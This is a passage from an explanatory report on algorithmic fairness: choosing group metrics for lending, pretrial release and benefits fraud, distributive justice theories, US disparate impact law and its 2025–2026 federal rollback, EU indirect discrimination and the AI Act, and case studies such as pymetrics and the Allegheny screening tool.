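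A loan helps a borrower who repays it but can ruin one who defaults, so Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity metric covers only people who would repay. Requiring equal approval rates risks more loans to people who are likely to default. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes research showing that fairness constraints can push a bank to make such loans to members of a disadvantaged group. Their defaults then lower the group's average credit score and make later loans harder to get. But Weerts and colleagues think that unjust circumstances could justify a more lenient policy for women, for example if women default more often because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Someone who agrees that the circumstances are unjust may still prefer a subsidy or a longer repayment period to riskier loans.

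Pretrial release is the most contested of the four. Detention takes away the liberty of people who have not been convicted, so a group has a serious complaint if its harmless members are wrongly jailed more often than those of other groups. Weerts and colleagues add that people already harmed by past injustice have a reason to reject a tool that reproduces its effects. But equalising error rates may require a court to release some defendants from one group at a risk level for which it would jail others. If their victims tend to live in the same neighbourhoods as they do, that group would also suffer more of the resulting crime.

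A court can avoid part of this dispute by changing what a flag does. If the tool predicts missed court dates and the court offers flagged defendants a free ride instead of detaining them, being flagged becomes a benefit. The main worry is then that the tool will miss people who need a ride, so the true positive rate matters more than the false positive rate.

### Theories of justice behind the metrics

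Some researchers have tried to derive the choice of metric from a theory of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy about who should get what. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) breaks every group metric into four moral choices: how to value each result for the people affected, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim, and what pattern of distribution is just.

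This makes it easier to see what some disagreements are about. In the invented benefits office, a supporter of equal selection rates and a supporter of equal false positive rates can both treat a flag as a harm, compare the same groups and want equality. They disagree only about whether everyone is equally entitled to avoid a flag, or only people with valid benefits claims.

The standard metrics all treat equality as the ideal distribution, but philosophers have defended other distributions. Suppose a lender serves two groups of equal size and can choose between three policies. The figures show applicants' average gain after subtracting the harm to those who default.

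| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | £100 | £100 |
| Policy 2 | £200 | £140 |
| Policy 3 | £320 | £120 |

A strict egalitarian picks Policy 1, although both groups would do better under Policy 2. Choices like this are the basis of the levelling-down objection to equality. The maximin principle, which John Rawls made famous, is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, so its supporters choose Policy 2. Prioritarians add up everyone's gains but give extra weight to the worse-off group. With double weight, they prefer Policy 3 (2 × 120 + 320 = 560) to Policy 2 (2 × 140 + 200 = 480), and they prefer Policy 2 only if the weight is above six. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so if £120 is enough, they accept Policy 2 or Policy 3. An evaluator who reports only the gap between the groups would rank Policy 1 first and omit that both groups would be better off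 under Policy 2.

The metrics follow these theories less closely than they appear to. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), a strict egalitarian would allocate a resource to make people's overall holdings as equal as possible. Equal selection rates, however, don't account for what people already have. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that most such theories are about individuals, so they are difficult to apply to structural injustice between groups. Men and women can have the same average gain while some women get nothing. Rawls also intended his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so a bank can't justify its lending policy just by citing him.

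The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that no single pattern of distribution is correct, because different goods have different principles of distribution. A community may believe that medical care should go to people who need it and jobs to people with the right qualifications. Injustice occurs when having one good improperly determines who gets another, as when money buys better medical care. The care-management tool did something similar by ranking patients by cost, which favoured those who already had better access to care.

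Wielinga's *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* turns Walzer's theory into questions for an evaluator: which goods a decision distributes, what principle should govern each good, who distributes it to whom, and what principle the tool follows in practice. The paper applies these questions to a tool that picks people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. The good is social security, which should be distributed according to need. Wrongly withholding something a person needs is a serious harm, so the benefits office should keep false positives low for everyone. The standard metric closest to this goal is balanced false positive rates.

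Wielinga acknowledges two weaknesses in the theory. A large and diverse society may not agree on what a good is for. Also, although the theory rules out racial discrimination in benefits, it gives little help in deciding which groups to compare, because race and sex are not goods that anyone distributes.

Welfare economists weight different people's gains and losses. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a developer who maximises average accuracy has already chosen weights, because counting everyone equally is also a position on how to distribute value. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population. One tool is wrong for 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, or 7.5% of people overall. Another is wrong for 8% of each group. A developer who looks only at accuracy would pick the first tool, but one who counts each error for a minority member as 1.25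 errors would pick the second. A small preference for the minority therefore changes the decision here, though the calculation can't establish whether 1.25 is the right weight.

### Following a decision tree

Ruf and Detyniecki turned this kind of reasoning into a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. At each step, the evaluator answers a question, and the answer rules out some metrics. Here is one path through the tree for the invented benefits office.

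1. **Does a policy require equal representation, such as a quota?** No. If it did, the office would have to equalise selection rates or the number of people selected.
2. **Should the metric reflect a difference in base rates?** Yes. The rates are 20% and 40%, and the office believes that the difference is real.
3. **Is there a reliable record of the truth?** Yes. Staff checked every claim.
4. **Does fairness depend more on precision or on the true positive rate?** Precision, because a flag is a burden.
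5. **Does the tool produce a score or a label?** A label. This leads to equal precision, whereas a score would lead to calibration.

The office passes, despite its unequal false positive rates.

The fourth step involves a contestable judgement. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that an insurer looking for fraud should limit the number of people it wrongly suspects, and so should keep precision equally high for every group. But equal precision doesn't give innocent people in each group the same chance of avoiding suspicion. Wielinga considered almost the same decision and chose false positive rates.

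The second step depends on a view of society. Ruf and Detyniecki connect it to two worldviews that Sorelle Friedler and colleagues described in 2016. In one, the data show real differences between groups; in the other, the groups are fundamentally equal and any difference in the data is a distortion to correct. The evaluator must also choose between these views before the third step, although the base rates come from the same record whose reliability is in doubt.

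Ruf and Detyniecki use reoffending as an example of an outcome that is hard to establish. They recommend equal selection rates when no trustworthy record of the outcome is available. An evaluator who followed that advice for pretrial release would judge COMPAS by a test that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe relied on.

Ruf and Detyniecki say that other paths are possible and that the tool is meant to support a decision rather than impose one. The tool's main value may be as a record, because a claimant who sees the path above can object to the fourth answer. This is more useful than learning only that the office passed a fairness test.

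### Which metrics people choose

If the choice rests on values, one option is to ask the people affected. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people with no training in building AI and asked them to assess a tool that used a German dataset with 20 attributes to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Over nearly two hours, each participant chose which attributes to check, picked a metric for each one and set the largest unfairness they would accept. They could also invent a metric. The researchers analysed data from 26 participants, leaving out four who wanted to discuss which inputs the tool should use rather than how its results differed between groups.

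The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of an attribute and a metric.

| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| The participant's own metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar applicants get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality or equal precision | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

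Twenty participants used different metrics for different attributes, and only six used the same one throughout. One participant used a different metric for each of four attributes, including equal opportunity for foreign worker status and conditional statistical parity for gender. Most of the metrics participants invented combined existing ones. Participants also considered attributes well beyond those protected by law. Fifteen wanted to check for unfairness between people with and without a registered telephone, an attribute some considered irrelevant to credit.

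They were also strict, tolerating on average only 3.2% unfairness in equalized odds between foreign and other workers, far below the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows.

These results are good evidence that using one metric for every attribute doesn't match how people think about fairness, but the counts should be treated cautiously. The participants were mostly young graduates, and nine said that the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand. Luo and colleagues described counterfactual fairness as changing one attribute while keeping everything else the same, so the most popular choice tested whether the tool uses an attribute directly, which is different from Kusner and colleagues' metric. The researchers also took applicants' gender from an unsuitable column that *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* criticised others for using.

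Another survey found limited support for equal selection rates. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight participants gave to three families of metrics when judging a model used in surgery. For race, the weights were 0.44 for separation, 0.42 for sufficiency and 0.14 for independence. For gender, they were much closer, at 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29.

People's judgements also depend on what they believe caused a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, showed 85 people, most with some technical knowledge, a series of imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one example, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three final systems. One was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and one kept the original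 gap.

When participants knew nothing about the separate models, they preferred the system with equal and higher accuracy. When they knew that the separate models differed, they gave their highest average ratings to the system that kept the gap. They generally rated it above even the system that raised accuracy for race B to match race A's without lowering race A's, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. If the race with better results also had more training data, participants showed no clear preference.

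Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracy figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% for everyone was achievable. Either way, it would be odd for a hospital to refuse an improvement for race B that leaves no other group worse off because survey participants rated it less fair. Surveys can show which results people will find hard to accept, but a majority's preference doesn't justify a policy to the minority it harms.

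### Arguments against relying on a metric

Some critics argue that no metric captures fairness. Wielinga draws on earlier work that describes three traps. A metric can leave out what happens around the tool, may not suit another setting, and reduces a moral idea to a formula. In Rotterdam's welfare investigations, for example, equal error rates between groups would not have made the home visits respectful or given anyone a better chance to object.

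This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of fairness, but a weaker one against testing at all. Claimants who suspect that a tool treats their group worse need figures to show it, and a metric can supply that evidence without defining fairness. People with different moral theories can also agree on a metric. A utilitarian may want equal false positive rates because wrongful investigations cause suffering and distrust, while an egalitarian may want them because innocent people have equal claims.

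Another objection is that an institution free to choose its metric will pick the one that makes it look best. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a model to predict patients' use of medical care and tested it with 12 metrics. For race, four metrics indicated bias against White people and eight indicated bias against Black people. A dishonest developer could have supported either conclusion by reporting only one metric. Meding and Hagendorff also simulated a tool whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, and three of the metrics still showed no bias.

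Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify a metric in advance, preferably in a public registration before they build the model. They are less sure about publishing every metric. Doing so exposes hidden assumptions, but it can also make any fairness problem look like a matter of taste, so developers who do it should explain why they discount some results. A law that fixed one metric for all decisions would prevent selective reporting more firmly, but it would also force a diabetes clinic and a criminal court to use the same test, which seems a serious drawback.

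A company that registers its fairness metric in advance may already know from a pilot which metric its tool will pass. The written justification therefore matters more than its date, because outsiders can compare the stated reasons with the features of the decision.

The most radical proposal is to stop equalising rates and weigh the consequences of each policy directly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes example is the best argument for this, because equalising rates there makes both groups worse off on average. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves more generally that, under broad mathematical conditions, almost any policy that satisfies equalized odds has an alternative that a decision-maker would prefer, however she balances good outcomes against diversity. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) adds that metrics measure only the immediate effects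 of a decision, so a policy that satisfies a metric may still cause greater harm overall.

But somebody has to decide which consequences are good, and that decision can be unfair too, as *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues. A hospital that values lower costs will judge the care-management tool's consequences excellent. Long-term effects are also harder to predict than error rates are to measure, and forecasts of them are harder for outsiders to check.

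Adding up gains and losses also has a moral limit. It works well for diabetes screening, where the person tested gets most of the benefit and bears most of the harm. It works less well for fraud investigations and pretrial detention, where the state burdens one person to protect others. An innocent defendant in jail has a valid complaint even if detention lowers the crime rate, and a court that tracks only total harm could miss that most of the people with this complaint come from one group. For decisions like these, an evaluator should compare false positive rates across groups even if the policy does more good than harm overall.

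## What discrimination law measures

Passing or failing a fairness metric does not determine whether a decision tool is lawful. In both the US and Europe, once a gap between groups has been shown, the legal question is whether the organisation had a good enough reason for the practice that caused it. American lawyers call a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

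### How a disparate impact case runs

The US doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held that the company had violated Title VII, the employment chapter of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1989 the Court made employers' justifications harder to defeat, and in 1991 Congress reversed that change and wrote disparate impact into the statute.

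A disparate-impact case now has three steps, as described in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. Suppose an employer's tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. It invites 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women to interview.

1. **Disparity.** The women must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the gap. Here they would show that the tool's treatment of career breaks explains the lower invitation rate.
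2. **Justification.** The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with evidence that people without career breaks do the job better.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The women can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact. They might show that the tool predicts performance just as well without the work-history input, and would then invite 27% of men and 24% of women.

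Selection rates matter mainly at the first step. The third step may matter most for software, because developers can often build several models with similar accuracy but different disparities. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for such models. A search might find a model like the one in the care-management study, where a different target outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients.

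US law also restricts how an employer may close a gap. The 1991 Act forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer who followed Hardt and colleagues in setting a separate threshold for each group would therefore probably break the law in US hiring. Removing an input for all applicants is much safer legally.

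### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. In the example above, the ratio is 20/30, or 67%.

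Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. Courts often look at statistical significance. In a 1977 case about juries, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is an implausible explanation for a result more than two or three standard deviations from what random selection would produce. The two tests can give different results, as they do for these invented employers.

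| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 4.2 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance, while the large employer passes with one that almost certainly isn't. Statistical significance doesn't show whether the large employer's gap of three percentage points is big enough to matter, because any gap becomes significant with enough applicants.

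Engineers often treat the ratio as if it were the law. A table of metrics in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. The HRD trade press article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* calls the four-fifths rule "the standard threshold" in US employment discrimination law. *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), by Elizabeth Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen, argues that fairness software has turned a rule of thumb for one part of a case into a substitute for the whole doctrine.

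*Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, shows that an employer can miss a legal problem if it checks only its final selection rates. Connecticut made employees pass a written test before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates passed at 68% of the White rate. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, but the Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it.

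The rule is also awkward for tools that impose burdens, because the result depends on whether it is applied to the people flagged or the people left alone. If a fraud tool flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 2, but the ratio of the rates at which people are left alone is 96/98, or 0.98, which passes easily. DWP applied its version of the rule to flags, which is the stricter choice here. Neither ratio has any special status in British law.

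### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish these ratios. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use for hiring and promotion in the city. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), employers' main duties are to commission an audit every year, post a summary on their website, and tell candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool on them.

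The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median. The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. Including combinations is a strength because it can reveal disparities that the separate comparisons miss. The invented employer that favoured Black men and White women for interviews would have ratios of 1 for race and for sex, but ratios of 0.67 for Black women and White men.

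The audits omit age, disability, religion and every other attribute. They also don't test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well, so they are of little use in the second and third steps of a disparate impact case. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that outweigh other criteria or effectively replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, and outsiders can't check.

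The city has also struggled to check compliance. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

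Better inspections may not fix the incentives. A low ratio posted on an employer's website could help somebody sue the employer, while fines start at $500. An employer that isn't sure whether the law covers its tool therefore has a good reason to decide that it doesn't.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 against the use of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory. The EEOC has deleted its guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

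In the most far-reaching document, an opinion of June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that Title VII prohibits only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. This would change all three steps of a case. At the first step, workers would need stronger proof that the practice caused the gap. At the second, courts would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and an employer would lose only if its practice was irrational or arbitrary. At the third, workers would have to prove that their alternative works just as well, including on cost, and a reasonable doubt would favour the employer.

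Other agencies have made similar changes:

- In July 2026 the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules, according to the law firm NT Lakis.
- In the same month the Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule for schools, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
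- In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action for November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review. The change would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

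On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, which they had done since 1966. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, said some companies had misused the figures to favour particular groups, and that the EEOC can still subpoena data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said erasing the data will make discrimination harder to prove. The vote may also cause a problem in New York City, because Local Law 144 defines its race and sex categories by reference to the federal report.

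### What the states are doing

None of these actions repeals Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims, and courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's reading. Fourteen state attorneys general, including Massachusetts's, made this point in September 2026 in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, writing that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a statute through orders, rules or memoranda, and that state laws also remain in force.

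States differ, however, in how they treat AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated decisions and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in 2025 legislators postponed its start.

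### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched US case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, rather than the employers that use it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's tools. His 2023 suit alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of their hiring. In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

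Workday argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address age claims, so it offers Workday little direct help with them.

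In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxy variables, after throwing out an earlier version. HR Dive reports that one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, linked her rejections in the revised complaint to screening on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery.

A May 2026 order may matter more to evaluators. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protects it. Companies may test more candidly if they know the results will stay private, but the applicants then have to measure any disparity themselves, without the best evidence. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

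### The arguments over disparate impact

Opponents argue that disparate impact liability encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better on it, so the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. Candidates who had passed sued instead, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of their race. Most hiring requirements affect some group more than another, so employers could often face this choice. Equalizing selection rates across groups may seem cheaper than defending a test, especially when the Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study.

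Opponents also point out that Title VII prohibits decisions made "because of" race or sex, which suggests a concern with motives. On this view, a disparity is useful evidence of hidden intent but not wrong in itself.

The attorneys general reply that only unjustified disparities are unlawful, so an employer with a good reason for its test can keep it. They also argue that removing needless barriers benefits everyone. The facts of *Griggs* support this. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, so a diploma requirement also kept most White men out of jobs they could have done well.

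For decision tools, supporters also argue that a law limited to intentional discrimination would not cover a developer who creates a large disparity by choosing a target outcome carelessly, without wishing anyone harm. Even when a developer does intend to discriminate, applicants rarely see enough of the system to prove it.

Much of this disagreement is about how demanding the second step should be. If employers can barely satisfy it, they will be tempted to use quotas, as opponents argue. If any rational purpose is enough, that temptation mostly disappears, but so does protection against tools like the care-management one, since predicting costs accurately is a rational business aim. Congress wrote "business necessity" in 1991, which is hard to read as merely "rational". But the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way in 2026, and it may accept the same argument about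 employment.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's equality directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. EU law has no four-fifths rule for measuring that disadvantage. An organisation can defend the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

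Judges decide case by case what counts as a particular disadvantage. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this gap did not appear large enough by itself, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. British judges later found, by a majority, that the gap had persisted long enough to need a justification, and that the government had provided one.

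Some cases involve no rates, so a fairness metric would add nothing to the analysis. A Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily, and at ordinary height elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering. In 2015 the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether the company had other ways to do this, and to take account of how offensive and stigmatising the practice was.

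Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the European cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges used statistics inconsistently and often relied on intuition, so a developer can't write a single test that reproduces the law. They recommend that developers report a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances among otherwise comparable people. A judge would still decide whether the result is acceptable. This flexibility suits unusual cases like the meters, but it gives much less guidance to a company that wants to know before launch whether its hiring tool is lawful.

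### The AI Act and the draft standard on bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also limit biased feedback loops. The system's instructions must describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

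Under the July 2026 amendment, these duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone tools and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a maximum allowed gap between groups, so a provider could comply fully and still have to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. Following it would be voluntary, but if the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will have to presume that a provider who follows it meets the AI Act duties it covers. The presumption would not extend to the equality directives, so a court could still find that a tool indirectly discriminates even if its provider followed the standard.

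## How pooling, cut-offs and test conditions change the result

Two evaluators who agree on the target outcome, the groups, the metric and the law can still reach opposite verdicts from the same records. They may pool different sets of decisions, set different cut-offs, or disagree about whether to test the tool alone or as staff use it. A 2026 study of the hiring company pymetrics shows how much the choice of which decisions to pool can affect the result.

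### One average for 1,746 positions

pymetrics screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trains a model to tell the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5 out of 1. Employers probably reject most of the others without reading their applications.

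In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's results in the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

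Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was also statistically significant. For significance, they used this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If z is 1.96 or more, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than about one time in twenty. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they made the test stricter to account for the large number of positions.

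| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group's rate there had matched the highest | 11,513 | 29,320 |

(A summary by the researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected. That is the share of applications. The share of applicants who tried for at least one such position was 30.7%.)

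An invented employer with two jobs shows how an average can hide this.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the test, with a z of 2.9, but the pooled figures show no gap. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

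Gaps in opposite directions probably explain only part of the pymetrics result, because only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Dilution probably matters too, since the average combines a minority of positions with large gaps and many with small ones.

Pooling can also create a gap. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. Peter Bickel and colleagues showed in 1975 that most departments had no such gap. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

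Tests are usually best run at the level where someone makes the decision. Under US guidelines, the test applies to each job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling jobs from many employers is an improper, or at best incomplete, reading of those guidelines. New York City's bias-audit rules nevertheless let a vendor combine data from several employers, and the city's worked example seems to merge different positions. But splitting the data further can make every sample too small to test, as could happen if an employer gave one job 20 different titles.

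### What the pymetrics data leave out

Nearly 60% of the applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected. That is plausible, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if the people who answered did better or worse than those who didn't.

The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they could not tell whether a model with smaller gaps would have served the employer equally well. Their results could justify an investigation but don't show that any employer broke the law. The United States' four-fifths rule has no legal force in other countries, where many of the applicants lived. London was the most common city in the data.

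Testing each position separately still doesn't show how often the same person is rejected by several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would be. Some of the models served more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies could unknowingly get the same score twice.

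For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections were about as common in that experiment as would be expected by chance. But the economists designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas weaker real applicants would be rejected more often by any set of employers. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

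### Scores for children, labels for households

The developers of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested it on one unit of analysis, but the county uses it on another. Since August 2016, staff who handle calls about suspected child neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. (State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect.) For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data.

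The call screener sees only the highest score in the household, or a label. If any child scores 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the label is "high risk" and the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

The ACLU's 2023 audit *The Devil is in the Details* gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. The family is reported over concerns about the five-year-old, whose score is low, but the teenager's score makes the whole household high risk.

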